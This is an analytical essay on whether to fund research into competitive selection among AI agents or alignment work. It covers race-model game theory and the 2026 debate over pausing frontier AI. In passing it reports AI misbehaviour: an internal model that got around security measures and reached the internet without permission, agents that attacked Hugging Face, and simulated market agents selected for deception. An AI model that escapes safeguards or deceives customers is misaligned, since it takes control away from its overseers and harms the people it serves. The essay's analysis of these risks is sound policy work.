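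Deferral changes the answer more than anything else in the table. Suppose there is a chance d that aligned AI will solve selection whatever people do now. Work on selection then matters only in the remaining cases, so its gain falls to a × (1 − d) × Δs. Alignment work becomes more valuable, because success also brings help with selection:

gain from alignment work = Δa × [d + (1 − d) × s]

With a = 0.7 and s = 0.4, alignment overtakes selection once d is above about 23%. In the earlier example, deferral depended on four conditions, each with an 80% chance of holding. One of them was alignment, which a already covers. The other three would all hold about 51% of the time, so d would be well above the threshold. To favour selection instead, someone would have to be quite pessimistic about deferral or think selection work is unusually tractable.

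Work on selection can also improve deferral, for example by giving future AI systems good data on how populations of agents behave. If this work raised d from 50% to 52%, with s at 0.4, the gain would be about 0.8 points. That is slightly more than the 0.7 points from raising s directly, but less than the gain from alignment.

The last row of the table covers the case where competition shapes the first systems before they arrive. In that case, rules that stop markets from rewarding deception would also make alignment more likely to succeed. Even half a point of this benefit is enough to reverse the result when s is 0.8. Tests for deception also help with both problems, so assigning every project to just one of them can be misleading.

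Neglectedness affects how much the next dollar achieves. If each doubling of a field's budget brought the same gain, a dollar would achieve about 185 times as much in a field with $10 million as in one with $1.85 billion. That ratio greatly overstates the advantage of selection work, because the $10 million is one funding call rather than the whole field's budget, and the $1.85 billion includes governance as well as alignment. A field can also be small because nobody has found anything useful to do in it, so the merits of the proposals matter more than the ratio.

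### What there is to do

Douglas has published the fullest list of projects. He thinks a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of them in 10 to 20 hours, and he offered to comment on the first ten one-page plans sent to him. At the last update he had received seven, which suggests modest interest.

Several of the projects need mainly historians and social scientists. Economic models often assume that property rights will survive, so Douglas wants people to study when these rights have broken down and what has kept them stable. He also suggests studying how the British aristocracy lost power with so little bloodshed, and why Norway did not become a state that lives off its oil and neglects its citizens. Researchers could use findings like these to check Assadi's claim that AIs would respect human property to protect their own.

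The project Duvenaud most wishes he could do himself is finding indicators of human influence. Researchers would have to choose what to measure, forecast how it might change, and work out how governments could act on it without simply making the numbers look better. In his interview, Duvenaud mentioned one attempt, a "Gradual Disempowerment Index" by a group that includes one of his co-authors, who runs the forecasting site Metaculus. He thinks the hard part is defining the claims, because someone has to decide what it means for a group to want something before measuring whether it can still get it.

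Duvenaud is also working on a way to test forecasts of social change:

1. Train a language model only on text from before 1930.
2. Ask it to predict newspaper headlines from 1940, and score how likely it considered the real ones.
3. Improve the method of asking until the scores are good.
4. Use the same method with a model trained on text up to 2025 to predict headlines from 2035.

This would give researchers feedback within weeks on a question that otherwise takes a decade to answer. But a method tuned to the 1930s may fail when the main cause of change did not exist then.

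Other items on Douglas's list directly concern selection. He wants simulations of hundreds of agents that show which ideas spread and what the interactions select for, and tools that make such experiments easy to run. The market that Pilgrim and colleagues built shows that a small experiment of this kind is feasible.

Douglas's most ambitious proposal is a theory of "civilisational alignment". It would extend game theory to agents made up of other agents, so that researchers could explain formally why, for instance, the US Constitution has not led to a complete centralisation of power. He calls this extremely hard and extremely important, and his best guess is that people will have to wait for early aligned AI to solve it. That is a major concession to those who favour deferral, although he thinks it can't hurt to try in advance.

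### Greenblatt's alternative

Ryan Greenblatt disagreed with much of the list. In *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025), which took him about an hour and a half to write, he proposes three measures that he thinks would achieve more for the effort. ("The intelligence curse" is another name for the worry that powerful people will stop investing in everyone else once they no longer need human work.)

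The first measure would legally require AI companies to let outsiders retrain their models in depth. Many firms could then compete to offer versions loyal to the user, much as several web browsers are built on the same software from Google. This would spread power in some of the ways that publishing the weights does, with less risk that someone removes the safeguards against bioweapons. Greenblatt also wants to give every person an aligned AI representative that would invest their money competitively and warn them if they were about to lose power. His last measure is to use transparency, demonstrations and frequent releases to make the public more aware of what AI can do, so that people negotiate while they still have something to bargain with.

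He gives low priority to spreading AI through the economy and to making teams of people and AI more competitive, because companies already have huge incentives to do both. He supports redistributing wealth and preserving democracy but thinks work on them now would achieve less. He would leave the theory of civilisations to the AI representatives.

Greenblatt and Douglas disagree about how much it would help to develop AI that complements people. Douglas would like benchmarks that score models on how well they work with a human, since developers tend to improve whatever benchmarks measure. This might lengthen the period in which a person with AI outperforms AI alone, which Douglas considers crucial for getting useful things done. Greenblatt doubted that the delay would amount to much. He replied that full automation would soon follow anyway, and that making AI more useful to people would attract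 more investment in AI generally. Douglas answered that he did not consider this the most important work available, but thought it was neglected and likely to benefit from some hard thinking.

Rudolf Laine, who co-wrote "The Intelligence Curse", agreed with Douglas on the underlying question. He thinks the beliefs of a few laboratories drive the race to build AI that replaces people about as much as economics does, so better alternatives could change its direction. Another commenter replied that full automation accounts for more than 99% of AI's economic value, which would make any other path very hard to sustain. If the commenter is right, most attempts to build AI that complements people will fail because of selection among companies.

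Greenblatt's own measures also drew objections. One critic argued that AI representatives would arrive too late. Companies and governments with better staff would use AI more effectively than ordinary people until the representatives were good enough to make their users' skills irrelevant, and by then ordinary people would already have lost their power. The critic also expected governments to take over any central scheme for providing the representatives. Another commenter pointed out that the powerful are split into rival factions, which would resist each other's attempts to corrupt the scheme. A third asked what would happen if each citizen had one modest model while the government ran tens of thousands of better ones.

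The question about unequal computing power is the most damaging for selection. Under the strategy-stealing assumption, people are protected only in proportion to the resources they start with, so a representative can only help its owner keep a share they already have. Retraining rights have a similar limit, since outsiders would still depend on the models the company chose to release. Releasing models more often, as Greenblatt also suggests, would narrow the gap between outsiders and the company but not close it.

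Greenblatt does not recommend that people leave alignment to work on any of this. He works on misalignment himself because he thinks it is fairly likely to disempower everyone, whereas he doubts that the intelligence curse would disempower all humans. In the comparison above, he has a lower a and a higher s than Duvenaud, so his choice of alignment is consistent even if his three measures would work.

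Duvenaud, who once led a team at Anthropic that tested models for alignment, said that ordinary research on loss of control is still "massively underinvested in". He considers the question of how to align a whole civilisation even more neglected in relative terms, but much harder to make progress on. He did not claim to know whether the greater neglect outweighs the greater difficulty.

### Reasons to discount the work, and the replies

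Short timelines count against projects that take years. The head of Coefficient Giving's AI safety work thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and the organisation has a team that plans for that case. Suppose a set of rules takes five years to design and pass, and has no value unless it is in place before the first systems arrive. If the chance of having that long is 40%, the expected value of the rules is 40% of what it would be if there were certain to be enough time. Alignment research faces the same deadline and has to be done before it, whereas much of the work on selection can wait until afterwards.

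The reply is that some of this work can't wait either. If nobody measures an indicator in 2026, nobody can recover that year's value in 2030, and someone may make a permanent claim to territory soon after the first systems arrive. Timelines are also uncertain. Coefficient Giving's other AI teams cover a range of possible dates, and its leader thinks most of their work is worth doing even if AI takes much longer. This argument favours short projects and early limits on irreversible decisions over long programmes of institutional design.

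It is also often unclear whether a project would help or harm. Douglas's example is merging AI development into one nationalised laboratory. This would probably weaken the race between companies and so reduce the risk of misalignment, but it might make a coup easier and leave citizens with less power over the state. Even a successful theory of how to align a civilisation might start a struggle for power. If a project has a 60% chance of raising s by two points and a 40% chance of lowering it by two, its expected effect is a gain of only 0.4 points, a fifth of what its supporters hope for.

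This objection is strong against large changes in who holds power, but much weaker against research. Douglas thinks more ideas for indicators would be good in most circumstances, and he wants someone to check which solutions to one AI risk make another worse. An experiment on simulated markets is unlikely to do much damage, though developers could use its results to breed more persuasive agents.

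Feedback is also slow. The Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledged in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (2025) that its work typically takes years to produce measurable results, and that many of the projects it had funded were unfinished. A funder could support an unproductive approach for a long time without noticing. Experiments with agents give faster feedback, since Pilgrim and colleagues could see accuracy collapse within 25 rounds, but someone still has to show that real markets behave the same way. Alignment researchers face a similar problem because nobody can fully test a method for controlling highly capable AI before such AI exists.

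Finally, existing governance work may already cover much of what is needed. Duvenaud said that nobody opposes better institutions, forecasting and coordination, and that in this sense the problem is less neglected than it looks. Companies also have commercial reasons to stop their agents failing when they meet other agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation, announcing the multi-agent call in *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026), accepted that market forces would deal with some of these problems but expected others to "fall through the gaps". Harm that spreads across many owners is the most likely to be missed, since no single company would gain much by preventing it.

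Duvenaud argues that too few people are designing institutions that make full use of language models, and that too few take seriously the possibility that AI will outperform people at everything. He complained that most economists still build models in which AI ends up assisting human workers. A governance researcher who adds selection to an existing project might therefore achieve more than one who starts a separate field.

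### Who should work on it

People differ more in their skills than the table suggests. If a is 0.7, an engineer who could raise a by two points or s by half a point should stay in alignment unless s is below about 0.18. A historian of institutions might be twice as productive on selection as on alignment. If s is 0.4 and there is a 50% chance that aligned AI solves selection anyway, the historian would do equally well in either field. If that chance were lower, selection would be the better choice.

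On present evidence, the case for moving many alignment researchers to this work is therefore weak, but there is a much stronger case for recruiting economists, historians and political scientists who would not otherwise work on alignment. The obvious candidates for funding are population tests and measures of human influence. A second funding call the size of the multi-agent one would cost about two days of this year's expected giving, and its results would help show whether s is closer to 0.8 or 0.4.

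## What selection implies for pausing or accelerating frontier AI

Governments and companies can also change how fast frontier AI develops, which would give all safety work more or less time. People who agree that competition selects among AI systems and their makers, often badly, still disagree about the right speed. Some want to slow development before competition shapes many more generations of AI. Others fear that only careful developers would slow down and that careless ones would replace them.

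### One premise, opposite conclusions

The argument for slowing down is that fewer generations of models would pass before rules existed. Suppose governments need three years to agree on rules, and each new frontier model keeps 95% of the good traits of the last. If a new model comes out every six months, six generations pass and about 74% of those traits survive. If one comes out every nine months, four generations pass and about 81% survive. Developers under less pressure could also do safety work that would otherwise lose them customers.

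The argument for a pause works only if somebody uses the extra time to write the rules. It also assumes that frontier model releases set the pace of selection, although agents' prompts can change much faster.

The main objection to a partial pause is that careful developers would stop while the rest continued. In Price's equation, caution would then be associated with slower growth, so selection would work against it. If four of ten equal-sized developers paused for a year while the other six grew by 50%, the careful developers' share of the industry would fall from 40% to about 31%. If all ten paused, none would gain on the others, and caution would no longer be a disadvantage.

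A six-week pause at the same growth rate would leave the careful four with about 39%. People who make this objection therefore assume that pauses will be long or frequent, or that even a small lead is decisive.

Delay may also bring more competitors, because followers can pick up the leader's methods. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models this for agreements between rival powers. In its main example, a follower six months behind initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, longer than the original lead, because there is less to copy as the gap closes. More competitors make selection worse only if the newcomers are less careful than the present leaders, or if a larger field is harder to coordinate.

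Some people would speed up instead, hoping that an aligned leader could get far enough ahead to end the race, much like Bostrom's singleton. Suppose a careful developer has a 30% chance of a decisive lead and a 70% chance of aligning its system. If sprinting raises the first chance to 50% but lowers the second to 40%, the chance of achieving both falls from 21% to 20%. Even a successful sprint would help only if the winner then restrained everyone else, and several developers can persuade themselves to sprint for the same reason.

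Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours a "race to the top", in which a company's good practices put pressure on its rivals to adopt them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He admits, however, that the strategy works better for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

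The other argument for acceleration is that competition is the best way to decide which AI should spread. Land and others defend this as philosophy, but there is also a practical version, that markets find useful and reliable AI faster than regulators could. This assumes that customers can recognise what matters and will pay for it. In the simulated market that charged agents for every token, buyers kept paying for wrong answers, and accuracy collapsed.

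### A model of the race

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models when a race like this needs regulation. Two developers race to complete a number of steps, and the first to finish wins a large prize. At each step they also share some revenue in proportion to their speed. A safe developer pays a cost at every step and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer avoids that cost and moves faster, but may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned.

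In one of their main cases, the race takes 100 steps and the prize is 10,000. Revenue is 4 per step, safety costs 1, and unsafe developers are 50% faster. If the chance of a setback is 60% and nobody checks for unsafe behaviour, each developer's average payoff per step is:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe developer** | 51 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe developer** | 61 | 31 |

Two safe developers split the prize, which is worth 50 per step to each, and each also makes a profit of 1 per step on ordinary business. An unsafe developer facing a safe one wins the whole prize in about 67 steps. The prize is then worth 150 per step, plus 2.4 in revenue, but the developer keeps it only 40% of the time. That still averages more than 60 per step, compared with 51 for staying safe. This is another prisoner's dilemma, so both developers end up unsafe, although both would earn more if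 both were safe.

In this model, selection acts on developers' strategies, not on AI agents. Each of the 100 developers tends to copy those that earn more. Some use a third strategy, which starts safe and then repeats the rival's last move. That strategy has little effect in a short race, because developers using it have usually lost the prize before retaliation can help.

If p is the chance of a setback and s is the speed of an unsafe developer, two thresholds describe the short race:

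- Developers are better off if everyone is safe when p > 1 − 1/s.
- Selection favours safety when p > 1 − 1/(3s).

The thresholds leave out revenue, which is tiny compared with the prize. The first comes from comparing two safe developers, who each get half the prize, with two unsafe ones, who each get (1 − p)s/2 times the prize. The second comes from comparing each strategy's average payoff against an equal mix of safe and unsafe rivals.

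When s is 1.5, the risk thresholds are about 33% and 78%. Between them, selection leads developers to act unsafely even though they would be better off acting safely, so regulation helps. Above 78%, developers choose safety without regulation. Below 33%, Han and colleagues find that enforcing safety does harm because it delays benefits that are worth the risk.

The kind of rule also matters. In the model, a developer caught being unsafe loses its revenue for that step, but the prize is worth so much more that even certain detection would lower its payoff against a safe rival only from 61 to 60. If a regulator could deny unsafe winners the prize, doing so about 45% of the time would be enough for selection to favour safety. Slowing unsafe developers slightly would not be enough at this level of risk, because a developer that is 1% faster still wins everything.

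Adding developers makes the problem worse because it raises the chance that at least one is unsafe. Extending the calculation to five developers raises the upper threshold from 78% to about 94%. This supports the worry that a delay could bring in more competitors.

In a very long race, everyday revenue matters more than the distant prize, and safe strategies usually win. Han and colleagues find that developers in such races can be too cautious, and that encouraging them to take more risks would leave them better off. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), a later summary of this research, adds that punishing every unsafe developer can suppress useful innovation in short races.

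Han and colleagues' finding that regulation can do harm depends on their measuring social welfare by the developers' average payoff. A 20% chance of a setback may be acceptable if it means a bankrupt company, but not if it means a catastrophe for people outside the race.

A rule can also fail because it is too weak. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general AI model and another that adapts it for a particular use. In some cases, a low safety standard leads the first company to cut its own safety work, making the product less safe than it would be with no rule. Better standards can leave both companies richer and the product safer, because they commit each company to safety work it would not have risked alone.

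### How well the models fit

Real AI development may not have a single prize. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises existing models for concentrating on winner-takes-all races and leaving out the social setting. Companies can share safety tests or promise to distribute extraordinary profits. If several developers can prosper at once, a developer that is slightly slower loses much less than it does in the table.

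There is also little evidence that people behave as the models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, with a maximum setback risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. They predicted that people would choose safe development more often at 90% than at 60%, and that people who disliked risk would also choose it more often, but the results supported neither prediction.

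Among the 338 participants, the odds of acting unsafely were roughly 80% higher in the fullest analysis if an opponent had just done so. Participants who were behind also seemed more willing to take risks, although this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The researchers had not planned these tests in advance, so the experiment needs to be repeated. If developers behave the same way, a visible slowdown by one could lead the others to take fewer risks, but a developer that paused alone and fell behind might take more risks when it resumed.

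Rival companies might even slow down without a government requiring it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the firms' capabilities get ahead of safety research, they risk a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Suppose profits would grow by 10% a year if both raced and by 5% if both kept pace with safety research. Both firms would then do better by keeping pace if racing carried a constant disaster risk above about 5% a year.

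The firms race when the risk is very low, and racing stops being a stable outcome when the risk is very high. At risk levels in between, they may race or pace depending on what each expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Their analysis leaves out the harm to everyone else, which a profit-maximising firm has little reason to consider.

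### Which selection each kind of pause stops

A developer can pause alone or on condition that others do too. Governments can also agree on a pause and verify that everyone complies. These pauses affect different kinds of selection.

| Pause | Selection between firms | Selection between states | Selection between deployed agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | Continues, and works against the firm that pauses | Continues | Continues |
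| Conditional, among firms | Weakens among members, but outsiders gain | Continues | Continues |
| Verified and international | Weakens wherever the agreement applies | Weakens while states can detect and answer cheating in time | Continues unless the agreement also covers copying and modifying agents |

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that can race towards superintelligence or pause. A country that is ahead may be able to pause from a position of strength, while a country that is behind is tempted to cut corners to catch up. Whether both choose to pause depends on the size of the gap between them, what the winner would gain, and how much uncontrolled superintelligence would harm them.

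A law that slows only one country's developers can make the world less safe. In Gan's example, a monthly limit on risk reduces the leading country's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the global chance, because the follower keeps racing and can catch up when both countries' AI is already very capable. Restricting the follower's research or its access to the leader's methods gives the leader more time.

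A mutual pause avoids this problem, but Gan argues that it becomes harder to maintain over time. Computing power keeps growing, so a country that secretly resumes development can advance faster than it could have at the start. In the example, the follower would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier when the pause begins, but less than six after two years. That leaves the other side less time to respond, and both have to spend more on monitoring. Cooperation is worthwhile for 18.9 months. If each country could verify that the other was also doing safety research, cooperation would last 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to 31.8. Doubling that cost would make the agreement unworkable from the start.

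These figures come from assumed costs and benefits, so they are not forecasts, but they show how demanding a long pause would be. "Plan A", a proposal from the AI Futures Project, would have the United States and China pause for five years, about three times as long as the basic agreement lasts in Gan's example.

A training pause would do the least to limit selection between deployed agents. In the simulated market that charged for tokens, the model stayed fixed, just as it would under a complete training pause, but selection on the prompts still ruined accuracy.

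A long pause also leaves time for many generations of agents. If each generation lasts a day, the variant with a 1% advantage from the earlier example would grow from 0.1% of the population to about 23% during Gan's 18.9 months. The population could also grow much larger, because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, or eightfold in a year and a half, and companies could use much of it to run more copies of existing systems. A pause meant to weaken this kind of selection would need rules about copying and modifying agents as well as limits on training.

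### The pause debate in 2026

The idea of limiting the speed of AI development predates the events of 2026. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that leading developers could agree to cap the yearly growth of frontier capabilities, with an international inspectorate to enforce the limit.

In July 2026, the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" revived the subject. Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed it, urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI. This is a weaker demand than an immediate pause. In August, the technology writer Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the industry to a motor race under a caution flag, but noted that there was no formal agreement to slow down.

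Amodei gave the idea much more prominence in September. His two main reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. In 2023, he had seen little use for a pause, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He now thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it for alignment.

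His plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, developers in democracies would coordinate on standards and speed, and governments would then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed only to the first step. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither had endorsed the whole plan.

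Amodei also insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and to protect American models from theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. These measures could give the leader more time to pause, as in Gan's model, but could also make an agreement harder to reach. The headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China was calling the campaign a "Cold War tactic".

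Later that month, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that an internal model had got around security measures and reached the internet without permission.

The US president refused to slow AI development, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). On 29 September, he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audits. Audits could help verify a pause, but they do not slow development by themselves. The US and China also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which is much less than the inspections a verified pause would need.

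On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining from November until at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Lotz reports that no security incident prompted the decision. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller research projects continued, so the pause was only partial. In February, Anthropic had dropped its standing pledge to pause, so the delay shows that it could still pause alone for a short time without having promised to.

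Anthropic also now waits 14 days after a new frontier model's training ends before using it for research on more capable successors. Amodei wants Congress to require a much longer wait, of 60 to 90 days according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, citing Reuters. This would limit how many generations fit into a year. If an AI could build its successor in a day, there could be 365 generations a year. A 14-day wait would reduce that to about 24, a 60-day wait to six and a 90-day wait to four. If building a successor took six months, a 60-day wait would reduce the number only from two to about 1.5. The rule would therefore slow selection most if development became almost fully automatic, but it would not stop users from changing the prompts of agents already in use.

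OpenAI published its own proposals the same day in *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. These limits could rise as safeguards improve. The company said its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost", and argued for shared standards so that cautious developers would not fall behind. It suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. But UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a Chinese version of the article on the slowdown, reports that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their scores hard to compare.

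Companies may also be unable to agree among themselves to slow down, because a court could treat the agreement as an illegal cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. A law requiring a slowdown would avoid this problem. Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions were growing as power in Washington was about to shift. Critics such as the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam replied that Amodei had given no thought to controlling the regulator, and that rules could protect the largest companies from competition.

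Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi finds a gap in this position and asks Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant party. If he would, his main disagreement with supporters of a pause is about enforcement. If not, he must think the benefits of continuing, or his confidence in building AI safely, outweigh what a complete pause would gain.

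### Competition or selection?

Most of this debate is about ordinary competition. Amodei warns of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives, and OpenAI worries about careful companies falling behind careless ones. Neither discusses which traits AI agents would pass on over many generations. Han and colleagues model selection explicitly, but only among developers.

Amodei's race to the top comes closest to selection. He asks people who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Good practices would spread between companies by imitation, as strategies do in Han's model. Zvi objects that Anthropic also encourages its rivals to copy its pursuit of superintelligence. Responsible practices and the pursuit of superintelligence may both spread, and Amodei's account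 does not show which spreads faster.

A rule that put cautious firms at less of a disadvantage would weaken selection between firms, whatever its purpose. It would do nothing about an agent that gained customers by deceiving them unless it also covered how companies used, copied and changed their agents.

### Evidence that a pause weakens selection

A pause could slow frontier training without weakening selection if companies put the same effort into prompts, tools or the models of a rival that had not paused. Researchers would need to compare the strength of selection in the months before, during and after a pause to find out whether this happens.

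| What to measure | If selection weakens | If selection moves |
|---|---|---|
| Customers and investment | They stay with careful developers | They go to developers that did not pause |
| Changes to deployed agents | Harmful traits spread more slowly | Prompts and tools change faster, and harmful traits spread at least as quickly |
| Use of spare computing power | More goes to safety research | More goes to running and modifying agents |
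| Rivals' behaviour | They adopt similar limits | They cut safety work to use the opening |
| Progress after the pause | It resumes with better safeguards | A burst of development makes up the lost time |

Anthropic's delay is a first, imperfect test. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals, says Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Google therefore pressed ahead, but it may have planned those releases long before the delay. Investors did not obviously punish Anthropic, since its shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, according to UA.News. But a broker recommended the shares and the company joined a major stock index the same day, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay. Figures on how many customers switched, and whether they had wanted a newer model, would be more informative.

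Researchers could test how a pause would affect agents without waiting for a real one. They could run two copies of the market that charged for tokens, keeping the same model throughout in one and introducing a newer model every five rounds in the other. If accuracy fell just as quickly in both, pausing training would do little about that kind of selection. In a third copy, they could also limit how often agents' prompts changed. If accuracy lasted longer only there, limiting prompt changes would have the effect that people expect from a training pause.
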